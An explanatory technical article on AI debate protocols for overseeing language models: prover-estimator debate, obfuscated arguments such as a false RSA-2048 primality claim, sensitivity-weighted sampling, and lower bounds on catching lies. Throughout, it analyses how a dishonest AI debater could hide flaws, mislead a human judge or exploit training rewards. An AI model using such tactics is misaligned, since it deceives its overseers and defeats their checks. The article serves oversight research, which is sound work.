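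Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to debate reading-comprehension questions under a protocol that needs stable arguments. The models' subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support, and neither debater clearly improved. The experiment provides little evidence about stronger debaters because it used small models, shallow trees and no deliberately hidden flaws. It does show that a debater must learn to produce valid decompositions before anyone can assess whether they are stable.

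## Prover-estimator debate: winning without locating the flaw

In a recursive debate, $B$ normally wins by choosing a path that leads to the flaw. $B$ does not have to do this in prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025. The corrected version of July 2026 adds Chen, Li and Xun as authors. $A$, the prover, answers the question and splits claims into subclaims. $B$, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. $A$ must then say which of these probabilities is wrong, and whether it is too high or too low.

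Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the coder may not know where they are. A reviewer can still say that each part has an 80% chance of being correct, and the coder can't gain by disputing this without knowing which parts work.

### How a debate runs

The rounds count down from $d$ to 0. In the corrected version, a debate goes as follows:

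1. $A$ answers the question, and $B$ states the probability $p_d$ that the answer is "yes". A random draw turns $p_d$ into a yes or a no. If the draw matches $A$'s answer, $A$ receives $\rho^{-(d+1)}$.
2. In round $k$, $A$ says whether $B$'s probability $p_k$ for the current claim is too low ($a_k = 1$), too high ($a_k = -1$) or about right ($a_k = 0$). $A$ then splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
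3. $B$ gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. A random draw from these produces a list of answers $z$, and the aggregator $f$ turns the list into an answer $f(z)$ for the current claim.
4. $A$ receives the reward for the round and picks a subclaim. $B$'s probability for that subclaim becomes $p_{k-1}$.
5. In round 0, a person judges the claim that remains, and this verdict takes the place of $f(z)$.

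The reward in each round is

$$r_k = \rho^{-k}\, a_k\, \big(f(z) - p_k\big),$$

and $B$ loses whatever $A$ gains. Every round before the last tests whether $B$ is consistent. Suppose $B$ gave a module a 90% chance of being correct, then gave its parts probabilities under which the module is correct only 60% of the time. If $A$ said "too high", it earns 0.3 on average, multiplied by the weight $\rho^{-k}$. The whole debate needs only one human judgement.

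### A flaw that nobody can locate

Suppose $A$ claims that RSA-2048 is prime and argues for this by splitting the possible factors into five intervals, chosen so that, as far as either debater can tell, each is equally likely to contain the factor. $B$ runs the Miller-Rabin test and gives the claim a probability of 0, so $A$ does not get the initial reward.

$B$ knows that exactly one of the five subclaims is false but not which one, so it gives each an 80% chance of being true. Each of $B$'s draws contains a false subclaim, so the AND of the five is always false. This agrees with the 0 that $B$ gave at the start, so $A$ earns nothing from this check.

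$A$ picks an interval, and four times out of five it contains no factor. $B$'s probability that it contains none is then too low by only $\frac{1}{5}$. $A$ splits the interval into five again. $B$ gives this interval a 1 in 5 chance of containing the factor, so it gives each smaller interval a 1 in 25 chance. If the chosen subclaim is true, $B$ is off by $\frac{1}{25}$. With $q$ subclaims, the error is $1/q$ after one round, $1/q^2$ after two, and so on.

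After six levels, $B$ gives the remaining claim a probability of $1 - \frac{1}{15{,}625}$. If $A$ says "too low", it earns 0.000064 in nearly every debate but loses 0.999936 in one debate out of 15,625, so its average payoff is zero. Saying "too high" reverses the signs, and the average is still zero. When $B$ had to choose the path, $A$ won 15,624 out of 15,625 debates outright.

### Why the later rounds pay more

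Suppose $A$ is honest and $B$ lies. $A$ defends a true claim with two levels of majority votes, each over five true subclaims, so $\rho = \frac{5}{3}$. $B$ gives the claim a probability of 0. To stay consistent, $B$ must make at least three of the five subclaims false in every draw, so some subclaim gets a 60% chance of being false. $A$ picks that one. $B$ can then stay consistent by giving each of the claims below it a 36% chance of being false.

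$B$ can return to the truth at any point, but it pays the same price wherever it does so:

| Where $B$ returns to the truth | Size of the inconsistency | Weight | $A$'s reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Second split | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Never, so the person catches it | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |

Stability lets $B$ shrink the lie by at most a factor of $\rho$ per level. The weights grow by the same factor, so waiting doesn't help $B$.

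The general calculation is short. Let $e_k$ be the error in $p_k$. $A$ always picks the subclaim with the largest error, $e_{k-1}$, so by stability $f(z)$ is wrong with probability at most $\rho e_{k-1}$. The expected reward in round $k$ is therefore at least

$$\rho^{-k}(e_k - \rho e_{k-1}) \;=\; \rho^{-k}e_k - \rho^{-(k-1)}e_{k-1}.$$

When these are added up, each negative term cancels the positive term of the next round. The human verdict in round 0 pays $e_0$, which cancels the last one. All that remains is $\rho^{-d}e_d$. The initial reward adds $(1 - e_d)\rho^{-(d+1)}$ on average, so $A$'s total is at least

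$$\frac{1 + (\rho - 1)\,e_d}{\rho^{d+1}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}.$$

$B$ does best with $e_d = 0$, which means telling the truth. In the example this costs $B$ 0.216 instead of 0.36.

These rewards also improve the training signal. With $\rho = \frac{5}{3}$ and six levels, an honest prover earns at least 0.028 on average. The prover who obfuscated the factors of RSA-2048 usually earns 0.000064, over 400 times less. The developer can see this difference in ordinary debates and doesn't have to wait for the rare one that reaches the flaw.

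### The two halves of the theorem

For a fixed distribution of questions, the main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has two parts.

- Completeness: if the decomposition is $\rho$-stable and $A$ can answer every subclaim in it, there is an honest strategy that earns $A$ at least $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ on average, against any estimator of any size. Both conditions may fail on a small share of questions.
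- Soundness: for every prover strategy and every $\eta > 0$, there is an estimator of size $O(q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2)$ that holds $A$'s average payoff to

$$\frac{\Pr[A \text{ answers correctly}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

Here size means the number of gates in a circuit, and each gate may consult $A$'s strategy.

The honest strategy depends on provability, the condition that $A$ can answer every subclaim. $A$ has to know whether the current claim is true to say which way $B$ has erred, and which subclaims are true to pick $B$'s worst estimate. Suppose a coder is sure that a program is sound because it resembles thousands of others. The coder could offer a hundred claims about particular functions as evidence, but if it can't tell whether each claim is true, $B$ can assign each a probability of 70% and the coder can't exploit that.

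Provability and stability are separate requirements. If a number is prime, $A$ knows that no interval contains a factor, so it can answer every subclaim in the interval argument. But the argument is a conjunction of many subclaims, so it is too unstable for the protocol.

An honest prover loses with a fragile argument, as when the two-level example uses ANDs instead of majority votes, with the same weights. $B$ again gives the true claim a probability of 0, but this time it can stay consistent by giving each subclaim 80% and each claim at the next level 96%. The person catches an error of only 0.04, so $A$ earns 0.04 instead of the promised 0.216. $B$ gave the same probabilities when the argument was obfuscated.

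Soundness doesn't depend on stability or provability. A dishonest $A$ may use any decomposition, including one with subclaims that nobody can answer, and a suitable estimator still exists. This is why Brown-Cohen and Irving say that stability matters for usefulness but not for safety. But the 2025 version of the paper adds that if a developer uses independent evidence to make a fragile argument stable, safety depends on the evidence really being independent, and the protocol doesn't check that.

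### Probabilities that the prover can't beat

The soundness proof has to produce good probabilities for subclaims that $B$ may be unable to evaluate. To make this possible, it requires only that $A$ can't tell the probabilities from the truth.

Suppose that over many debates $A$ makes 1,000 claims about functions, 200 of which are false. $B$ gives each an 80% chance of being true. If $A$ has no idea which ones are false, it can't profit. But suppose $A$ notices that claims about date handling fail more often, with 80 false out of 200. It can then say "too high" on only those claims and earn 0.2 per claim on average. $B$ can stop this by giving the date claims 60% and the other 800 claims 85%. $B$ still doesn't know which claims are false, but $A$ can no longer profit from what it knows.

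In the formal definition, $g(x)$ gives the correct answers to the subclaims, $h(x)$ is $B$'s distribution over possible answers, and $t$ is a test that returns a number between $-1$ and $1$. The estimates are indistinguishable from the truth up to $\delta$ if, for every test in some class,

$$\left|\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\; z \sim g(x)}\big[t(x, z, h(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x,\; z \sim h(x)}\big[t(x, z, h(x))\big]\;\right| < \delta.$$

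The class contains the small programs that query $A$ a few times, which is enough to compute $A$'s rewards. The idea resembles outcome indistinguishability, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021 to define when a predictor's forecasts can't be told apart from real probabilities.

The proof applies this twice in each round, to $B$'s earlier probability for the current claim and to the answer computed from $B$'s new probabilities. $A$ can barely distinguish either one from the truth, so it can gain at most about $2\delta$ from any difference between them. These bounds add up to $(2d+1)\delta$ over the whole debate, so the proof sets $\delta = \eta/(2d+1)$.

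The proof constructs the estimator by first giving every combination of answers the same probability. If one of $A$'s tests distinguishes these estimates from the truth by at least $\delta$, the estimates are shifted in the direction given by the test, as with the date claims. This step is repeated while any such test remains. The procedure is online gradient descent, a standard method for reducing errors step by step, and a known bound shows that it must end after a number of steps proportional to $1/\delta^2$. The finished estimator only has to repeat the recorded shifts, using $A$ to find where each one applies, so it doesn't need much more computing power than $A$, at least in the theoretical sense.

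However, nobody can run this construction, because each step compares the estimates with the true answers, and a developer who had those would not need a debate. In the example, the rule "60% for dates and 85% for everything else" is easy to follow, but finding those numbers required knowing which claims were false. The proof shows that a small estimator exists without giving a usable way to find it.

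### What the equilibrium guarantees

The soundness half chooses the estimator after seeing the prover's strategy:

$$\forall A\;\exists B:\; B \text{ holds down } A\text{'s average payoff}.$$

This leads to a leader-follower (Stackelberg) equilibrium, with $A$ as the leader. The leader commits to a strategy, taking into account that the follower will respond as well as it can.

Suppose that $A$ answers a share $\gamma$ of the questions incorrectly in such an equilibrium. By soundness it earns at most $(1-\gamma)/\rho^{d+1} + \eta$, but it could earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ by being honest. So lying can't be its best choice unless

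$$\gamma \le \eta\,\rho^{d+1}.$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues set $\eta = \epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$. This limits the share of wrong answers to $\epsilon$, plus slack for play that is only approximately optimal and for questions where completeness fails. In the 2025 version, the limit including this slack was $4\epsilon$.

They point out that a developer can use $A$'s average payoff to check whether training has succeeded, since a prover that often lies can't match the average payoff of an honest one. This works only if $B$ is close to its best response, because a dishonest prover can also get a high payoff against a poor estimator.

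The follower has to adapt when the leader changes strategy. If $A$ switches from hiding errors in date handling to hiding them in currency conversion, $B$'s estimate of 85% for everything else is no longer good enough. Li and colleagues note that the winning estimator may depend on $A$'s strategy in complicated ways, and they expect training to be more stable when each side has one strategy that works against every opponent.

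The guarantee is also only an average over the distribution of questions. With $\epsilon = 1\%$, a prover could be wrong about 100 of every 10,000 pull requests, and the theorem allows all 100 to be in the code that checks passwords. If the distribution changes after training, the old estimates may no longer fool $A$. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras believed that some form of average-case analysis like this was necessary, but Li and colleagues have since found a protocol with a worst-case guarantee for the same class of problems.

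### How large the estimator has to be

Putting $\eta = \epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ into the bound on $B$'s size gives

$$O\!\left(\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2\,\rho^{2(d+1)}}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

The estimator can be compared with a procedure that reads all $q^d$ leaves. Each added level multiplies the estimator's size by about $\rho^2$ and the number of leaves by $q$, so as $d$ grows, the estimator can be smaller only if $\rho < \sqrt{q}$. An AND never meets this condition, because its $\rho$ is $q$. A majority vote over five subclaims meets it if all five are true ($\rho^2 \approx 2.8$) and only narrowly if one is false ($\rho^2 = 4$). With two false, $\rho$ is 3, and reading the whole tree takes less computation at any depth.

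Even in the best of these cases, the tree has to be enormous. The table assumes questions of 1,000 bits and $\epsilon = 0.1$, and it treats the constant hidden in the $O$ as 1:

| Depth | Leaves in the tree | Bound on the estimator's size |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15,625 | $7.5 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 20 | $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ |
| 56 | $1.4 \times 10^{39}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{39}$ |
| 100 | $7.9 \times 10^{69}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{59}$ |

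The estimator first comes out ahead at depth 56, when neither option is remotely feasible.

Suppose the tree has $n^c$ leaves, where $n$ is the length of the question. With five true subclaims per majority vote, the bound grows roughly as $n^{1 + 0.63c}$, which is smaller than $n^c$ once $c$ is above about 2.7. This is a polynomial saving, but only for arguments much longer than the question.

The width causes more trouble than the depth. The factor $2^{3q}$ arises because $B$ has to represent a probability for each of the $2^q$ possible lists of answers. The factor is a manageable 32,768 with five subclaims, but about $10^{89}$ with 99 research papers. So the bound is of no practical use for a vote over many papers, which is a natural example of a stable argument.

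However, the bound covers the hardest prover strategy, and many others are easier. In the factoring example, $B$ needed only the Miller-Rabin test and simple arithmetic. A trained network might also find compact estimates that aren't in the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether matching lower bounds on $B$'s size exist, so $B$ may be able to be much smaller than the table suggests.

### The error in the first version

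In the 2025 protocol, $B$ went through the subclaims in order and gave each a probability conditional on the answers drawn for the earlier ones. When $A$ picked a subclaim, its conditional probability became $B$'s estimate for the next round. The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, the overall chance that each subclaim is true.

In the example with five intervals, $B$ knows that exactly one subclaim is false. If the first four draws are "true", $B$ must say that the fifth is certainly false to be consistent. But those four answers are only simulated, and the fifth subclaim still has an 80% chance of being true. $A$ could pick it, say "too low", and expect to gain 0.8 times the round's weight, without knowing anything that $B$ doesn't.

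$B$ couldn't avoid this by treating the subclaims as independent. With an 80% chance for each, all five would be true in 33% of draws, although $B$ had said that the number was certainly composite. $A$ would then gain from the consistency check instead. With marginal probabilities, $B$ can use linked draws for the check and still use 80% for each subclaim in the next round.

The correction also simplified the rewards, which now grow by the same factor $\rho$ as the errors. The 2025 theorem set $\rho = \frac{1}{2}$, and its rewards grew by a factor that also depended on $\epsilon$.

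### A winning strategy may be hard to learn

Debate is a training method, so the debaters' strategies have to be ones that training can find. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that most theoretical work has ignored this requirement and analysed debaters who already know how the judge decides. In their model, two debaters face a series of questions and have to learn the judge's behaviour from its verdicts, without ever seeing the correct answers.

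One of their examples asks a single yes-or-no question over and over. The first debater gives an answer and chooses one of two arguments. One argument is decisive, and the judge always gives the correct verdict after hearing it. After hearing the other, the judge adopts the second debater's answer. At first, neither debater knows which argument is decisive.

Suppose each debater tries to minimise its losses in the worst case. The second debater's worst case is an opponent who is always right and always uses the decisive argument, because it loses every round against that opponent. Every strategy is therefore equally good by this standard, including repeating the first debater's answer. If the first debater starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument, which has a probability of 1 in 4, it wins every round and has no reason to change. On average, the answers are wrong in at least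 a quarter of all rounds, however long training lasts.

Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that the second debater could have avoided, a measure called regret. The second debater then benefits from contradicting the first every time, and the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5 in total. But in another of their games, opposed debaters who minimise regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's behaviour make at most one mistake.

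Errors by the judge can make learning much harder. For any number $d$, there is a game in which cooperating debaters make at most $d$ mistakes if the judge is reliable, but $k$ misjudged rounds can force a number of mistakes proportional to $kd$.

These games show that we can't assume training will find a good strategy just because one exists. That assumption is especially doubtful for the estimator, because the proof that it has a good strategy uses true answers that it would never see in training. It would see only one human verdict per debate, on a claim that $A$ selected. The games don't show that prover-estimator training would fail, though, because they are tiny and deliberately awkward, and their judges declare a winner instead of scoring the size of an error.

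### Barnes's criticism and the replies

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but found the paper's title a bit misleading. Pfau asked why she thought the result shouldn't much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. He suggested that she might already have seen obfuscation as a problem only for completeness, or might think the small estimators in the soundness proof are too inefficient in practice to matter. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. She and Christiano had asked how to tell honest arguments of a certain kind from obfuscated ones, and she had never denied that one could get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

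The theorem supports her view that completeness is the problem, because $B$ can answer a true AND with the same probabilities as an obfuscated one. The protocol improves on a judge who rejects everything suspicious, because we know exactly which true arguments survive. How useful this is depends on how many important claims have stable arguments that $A$ can answer in full.

Barnes said she would find a different protocol more promising, one that accepts a long and fragile argument if the debaters could quickly tell which branch contained any flaw. A list of intervals does not meet this condition, but a proof that a primality test works does, because the debaters understand the mathematics well enough to recognise a false lemma. Irving agreed with her.

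Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens when $A$ knows where the flaw is but $B$ doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes both have access to the same rules of thumb, as they would if they were copies of one model. In the proof, $B$ can consult $A$'s strategy directly. In practice, he thought that $B$ would need to see $A$'s reasoning or context, and that the approach would fail if $A$ were a much stronger or very different model.

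Charlie Steiner raised the problem of judges with a systematic bias, such as a tendency to disbelieve any claim that sounds negative. Because $A$ writes the subclaims, it can phrase them so that the human verdicts are inconsistent with one another. $B$ then has to contradict either the human or itself, and $A$ benefits either way. Irving agreed that this is a big issue and said that protocols might be able to resist some kinds of systematic error.

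Irving also thought that most experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation. He wanted more debates with human participants, and datasets designed to elicit the problem. Barnes favoured well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and wanted to measure success by whether they reach the right answer with very high reliability, rather than whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

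## Debate by sensitivity-weighted sampling, and its lower bound

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li and colleagues again let $B$ choose the path through the tree, but at random. The rules restrict $A$ to arguments in which a suitably weighted random choice has a good chance of landing on a false subclaim. $B$ can then win without knowing where the flaw is, and without producing probabilities that fool $A$, as it must in prover-estimator debate.

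### The rules

Before the debate, the parties agree on an aggregator, a depth $d$ and a limit $\rho$ on how sensitive each split may be. $A$ answers the question, and then each of the $d$ rounds goes as follows:

1. $A$ splits the current claim into $q$ subclaims and states an answer to every one of them. If the aggregator doesn't turn these into $A$'s answer for the current claim, $A$ loses.
2. $B$ computes the fractional block sensitivity of the aggregator at $A$'s answers. If it is above $\rho$, $A$ loses.
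3. Otherwise $B$ draws a subclaim at random, picking subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i / \sum_j t_j$. Here the $t_i$ are the best weights in the dual ("hitting") program, which puts a total weight of at least 1 on every set of answers whose reversal would change the result. The next round is about the subclaim that $B$ draws.

After the last round, a person answers the one question that is left. $A$ wins if its answer matches the person's.

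Suppose $A$ claims that a new version of a program is faster than the old one. Under the agreed rule, this is true if the timing tool is accurate and at least three of five benchmarks show an improvement. $A$ says that all six subclaims are true. To overturn the conclusion, either the tool subclaim or three benchmark subclaims would have to be false. The best weights are 1 for the tool and $\frac{1}{3}$ for each benchmark, or $\frac{8}{3}$ in total. $B$ therefore picks the tool with probability $\frac{3}{8}$ and each benchmark with probability $\frac{1}{8}$. Whether $A$ lied about the tool or about three benchmarks, $B$ picks a false subclaim with probability $\frac{3}{8}$. With equal weights, $B$ would pick the tool with probability only $\frac{1}{6}$.

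The weights change if $A$ admits that some benchmarks show no improvement:

| Benchmarks claimed to show an improvement | Sensitivity | Chance of picking the tool | Chance of picking each of these benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.67 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

With a limit of 3, $A$ loses if it claims only three improvements, even if the new version really is faster.

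A dishonest $B$ might object to a split that is within the limit, so $B$ should have to prove its objection, which it can do with a solution to the packing program. In the last row, $B$ lists the tool and the three benchmarks as four separate sets, each of which would overturn the conclusion by itself. The judge reverses the answers in each set, applies the aggregator, and sees that the sensitivity is at least 4. An optimal packing never needs more than $q$ sets, so the proof is short, and checking it takes no human judgement about the benchmarks.

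### Why a lie keeps its chance of being caught

Suppose $A$'s answer to the current claim is wrong. Let $W$ be the set of subclaims that $A$ has answered wrongly. Reversing the answers in $W$ gives the correct list of answers, which a valid aggregator maps to the correct result. The reversal therefore changes the result, so $W$ is a sensitive block.

The earlier proof that a flaw exists showed only that $W$ has at least one member. Now $W$ is also one of the sets that $B$'s weights have to cover, although $B$ doesn't know which one. If $\tau$ is the total of all the weights, then

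$$\Pr[B \text{ picks a subclaim in } W] = \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_{i \in W} t_i \ge \frac{1}{\tau} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

The first inequality holds because every sensitive block has a weight of at least 1, and the second because the split passed the check in step 2. If $B$ picks a subclaim in $W$, the next round again starts from a wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies. At the bottom, the person contradicts $A$. Over $d$ rounds,

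$$\Pr[A \text{ loses}] \ge \rho^{-d}.$$

$A$ may have unlimited computing power and may adapt each split to $B$'s earlier choices, but it has to state its answers before $B$ draws a subclaim, so it can't move the lie to one that $B$ didn't draw. Li and colleagues note that $B$ only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, whereas in the PSPACE theorem $B$ has to work out which subclaims are false.

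In the other direction, an honest $A$ wins every debate if it can find a tree in which every split is within the limit and it can answer every subclaim. If writing a split takes time $T_D$ and answering a subclaim takes time $T$, $A$ spends $O(d(T_D + qT))$ time per debate.

### What it costs to catch a lie

For a tree of width 99 and depth 3 with $\rho = 4$, the two quantities to compare are

$$\rho^d = 4^3 = 64 \qquad\text{and}\qquad q^d = 99^3 = 970{,}299.$$

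For example, the tree could be an argument in which every claim rests on a two-thirds majority of 99 pieces of evidence. $B$ then catches a lie with probability at least 1/64, whereas someone who picked a leaf at random would find a single false leaf with probability 1/970,299.

A one-in-64 chance of catching a lie is still far below what soundness requires. But an honest $A$ never loses, so the judge can run many debates and reject $A$'s answer after a single loss. Taking the majority outcome wouldn't help, because a liar could win most of the debates. With the single-loss rule, a lie has less than a 1% chance of surviving 293 debates. In general, Li and colleagues need $O(\rho^d \log n)$ debates to make the probability of error smaller than any chosen power of $1/n$.

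They note that doubly-efficient debate could settle the same dispute with only one human judgement, but that the debaters would then have to work through the whole tree. The two methods economise on different things:

| Method | Human judgements | Subclaims that $A$ has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks every leaf | 970,299 | about 970,000 |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 1 | about 970,000 |
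| Weighted sampling, 99% reliable | 293 | at most 87,000 |

Comparing 64 with 970,299 overstates the saving for $A$, because $A$ has to answer 297 subclaims in each debate and $B$ follows up only three of them. The saving grows with the depth of the tree, since $\rho^d$ is only about $N^{0.3}$ for a tree of this kind with $N$ leaves. At this width, the bound on the estimator's size in prover-estimator debate is too large to be useful.

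A developer can choose the limit. Raising it to 50 would allow narrow majorities, but at depth 3 the guaranteed chance of catching a lie would fall to 1 in 125,000. With a limit of 99, $A$ could use any split, and the debate would take as much work as an exhaustive search. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that the rate at which exploring a tree yields evidence about who is dishonest is what matters. $\rho^{-d}$ is a guaranteed minimum for that rate.

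The protocol rejects many obfuscated arguments because their sensitivity exceeds a set limit. Suppose $A$ claims that RSA-2048 is prime and splits the possible factors into five intervals. This split is an AND with sensitivity 5, so if the limit is 4, $A$ loses in the first round. An honest $A$ who defended a real prime this way would also lose. The implication tree, where each claim rests on an AND of two others, is within the limit because its sensitivity is only 2. But at depth 20, $B$'s guaranteed chance of catching the lie is only about one in a million, so the developer has to limit the depth as well.

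Rejecting $A$ after a single loss also makes the protocol sensitive to human error. If people misjudge 1% of the final questions at random, an honest $A$ has a 95% chance of losing at least one of its 293 debates. Asking five people each time and taking the majority would reduce this to about 0.3% if their errors are independent. Asking more people doesn't help if most of them share the same misconception.

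### A guarantee for every question

Unlike prover-estimator debate, the sampling protocol has a worst-case guarantee, which applies to each question separately. If $A$ is wrong about a particular pull request, the 293 debates about it will expose $A$ with at least 99% probability, however unusual the code is.

$B$'s rule also stays the same when $A$ changes its strategy, because the sampling weights depend only on the aggregator and the answers $A$ has just given. $B$ can use this rule because $A$ has to commit to an answer for every subclaim. In prover-estimator debate, $A$ doesn't state these answers, so $B$ has to supply its own estimates and adapt them when $A$'s strategy changes.

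Li and colleagues conclude that honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning that it is best whatever the other side does. This is exactly true for $A$ when it can find and answer a suitable tree, because honesty then wins every time. It is only approximately true for $B$. When $A$'s answer is wrong, repeated sampling wins almost every time, so another strategy could do only slightly better. In a single debate, though, a $B$ that knew where the lie was would do much better by going straight to it than by sampling.

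This difference matters if the developer rewards single debates during training. An $A$ that lies could still win up to 98.4% of them when $\rho^d = 64$. If an honest $A$ can't find a suitable tree for 5% of the questions and loses on those, it wins 95% of its debates, so a model that lied skilfully about everything could earn more. Treating all 293 debates as one game removes this incentive, because the liar then wins less than 1% of the games, but each reward requires 293 debates instead of one.

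### Computing the weights

The linear program has one variable for each subclaim but a constraint for every sensitive block. With five subclaims there are at most 31 blocks, but with 99 there may be around $6 \times 10^{29}$, which is too many to list.

For many natural aggregators, nobody has to list them. For example, if $A$ claims that the result of a majority vote or an AND is true, the subclaims that $A$ says are true are interchangeable, so $B$ can pick one at random.

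The program can be very hard to solve, though. Suppose the aggregator is a complicated logical formula and $A$'s answers make it false. If no other answers make it true, there are no sensitive blocks and the sensitivity is 0. Otherwise, the sensitivity is at least 1. Computing the sensitivity would therefore determine whether the formula can be satisfied, which is an NP-complete problem. Li and colleagues assume that the aggregator is a simple and efficient algorithm, but this does not rule out such a formula, because it is easy to evaluate even when its sensitivity is hard to compute.

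Even checking a proposed set of weights can be difficult. If all the weights are equal, $B$ has to find the smallest set of answers whose reversal changes the result. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) studies the same problem for machine learning classifiers, where it means finding the fewest inputs that must change to change the output. The problem takes polynomial time for a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, and is NP-complete for neural networks with several layers. So a weighted vote is a much safer aggregator than a trained network that computes a verdict from the subclaims.

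The proof works for any weights that put at least 1 on every sensitive block, so $B$ doesn't need the best ones. If $B$ can only find weights whose total is twice the minimum, its chance of staying on a lie in each round is half as large, so three rounds require eight times as many debates. With these weights, $B$ may also be unable to show that a split is over the limit, and an overly sensitive argument could be accepted.

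### Why about $\rho^d$ queries are necessary

Li and colleagues also prove that changing the rules can't reduce the number of oracle questions much further in their model. They combine the judge and an honest $B$ into a single checker that sees the entire tree, with every split already written out. The checker can exchange any messages with $A$ and ask the oracle up to $m$ questions, choosing each based on the earlier answers. Because the checker can do everything the judge and $B$ can do in a real debate, any limit on it also applies to the debate.

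Let $O_Y$ be an oracle that gives one answer at the root of the tree, and suppose that every split has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ under it. Then for every checker there is another oracle $O_N$ that reverses the answer at the root, while

$$\Big|\Pr[\text{checker accepts under } O_Y] - \Pr[\text{checker accepts under } O_N]\Big| \;\le\; \frac{m}{\rho^{d}}.$$

To give the right verdict with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ under both oracles, the checker needs $m \ge (1 - 2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ questions.

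The earlier tree has width 99 and depth 3, with exactly 66 of the 99 subclaims true at every split. To make the root false, the liar has to make 17 of its true subclaims false, which requires changing 17 below each of those, and 17 below each of those in turn. This changes $17^3 = 4{,}913$ leaves out of the $66^3 = 287{,}496$ that the liar can choose from. That is one in 58.5, slightly more than one in 64 because $\frac{66}{17}$ is slightly less than 4. A checker who asks ten questions at random among those leaves has at most a 17% chance of hitting one that changed. If none of the ten changed, the checker sees the same answers as if the root were true.

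The checker could instead concentrate on some of the leaves, but then the changes can go elsewhere. The general proof has three steps:

1. For each leaf, take the probability that the checker asks about it under $O_Y$. These probabilities add up to at most $m$. If $O_N$ differs from $O_Y$ only on a set $H$ of leaves, and $A$ behaves the same way in both cases, the checker's verdict can change only if it asks about a leaf in $H$.
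2. Let $R$ be the sensitivity of the whole tree, viewed as one large function of its leaves. Choose a sensitive block at random, in proportion to the weights of the best packing. Each leaf then falls in the chosen block with probability at most $1/R$, so the checker is expected to ask at most $m/R$ questions inside the block. At least one block does no worse than this average, and it can serve as $H$.
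3. Sensitivities multiply from level to level. At the root, there is a sensitive block of children that attracts at most a fraction $1/\rho$ of the checker's attention. Below each of those children is a set of leaves that reverses the child and attracts at most $\rho^{-(d-1)}$ of the attention paid to that child. Together, these leaves reverse the root and attract at most $\rho^{-d}$ of the total, so $R \ge \rho^d$.

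In the example, a checker that is right 99% of the time therefore needs at least 58 questions, and the sampling protocol achieves this reliability with 293. For any fixed reliability, both numbers grow in proportion to $\rho^d$ as the tree gets deeper. Li and colleagues call the protocol instance-optimal because the bound applies to each particular tree, not just to especially difficult ones. The two results match when all splits are about equally sensitive, because the protocol's guarantee uses an upper limit on sensitivity and the lower bound uses a minimum.

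Complexity theorists had already studied a similar quantity, which *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* traces to Aaronson's randomized certificate complexity, the expected number of queries a verifier needs when it may choose them at random. Li and colleagues note that earlier work on combining such functions gives the same $\rho^d$ scale, and that their version adapts it to a debate in which the tree is visible and the checker can talk to $A$.

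The bound would also apply to an average-case guarantee, because the random choice in step 2 doesn't depend on the checker. A liar could therefore hide the flaws this way without knowing how the checker works.

### What the bound assumes

The proof requires all the leaf questions to be different. If 99 subclaims joined by AND all lead to the question "Is this data set reliable?", one query settles them all, even though the split has a sensitivity of 99. The proof also allows $O_N$ to change any set of answers without changing the others, so it assumes that the answer to one question gives no information about the rest.

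The bound counts both the judge's queries and $B$'s, which are its predictions of what a person would say, so it doesn't conflict with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks one question but $B$ may have to predict the answers to all of them. *Debate is efficient with your time* likewise counts only what the judge reads. The sampling protocol could divide the work in the same way, with $B$ predicting the outcome of all 293 debates and asking for a human verdict on just one that it expects to win. But a dishonest $B$ could then pick the question that people are most likely to get wrong.

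Finally, the bound assumes that the checker's only sources of knowledge are $A$'s messages and the oracle. The debate about RSA-2048 breaks this assumption. An oracle that answered "no factor here" for every interval would contradict arithmetic, and $B$ can use the Miller-Rabin test to learn that the number is composite without querying any interval. The bound therefore doesn't show that obfuscated arguments about factoring are unbeatable.

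The lower bound rules out a protocol that accepts every true argument of sensitivity $\rho$, rejects the false ones, and needs far fewer than $\rho^d$ queries in this model. It holds even if the exchange is longer or $A$ gives more detailed explanations. But it doesn't determine whether the same claim has a less sensitive argument, or how much computation $A$ needs to find one.

### Two possible ways around it

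Li and colleagues first suggest using $B$'s ability to solve the same problems as $A$, perhaps by exploiting the limits on $A$'s computing power. In the sampling protocol, $B$ ignores what it knows about the subject. Suppose instead that an argument has three levels of ANDs, each over 99 mathematical lemmas, and that $B$ recognises the false lemma 90% of the time at each level. $B$ would then find the flaw in 73% of debates, compared with one in 970,299 by sampling.

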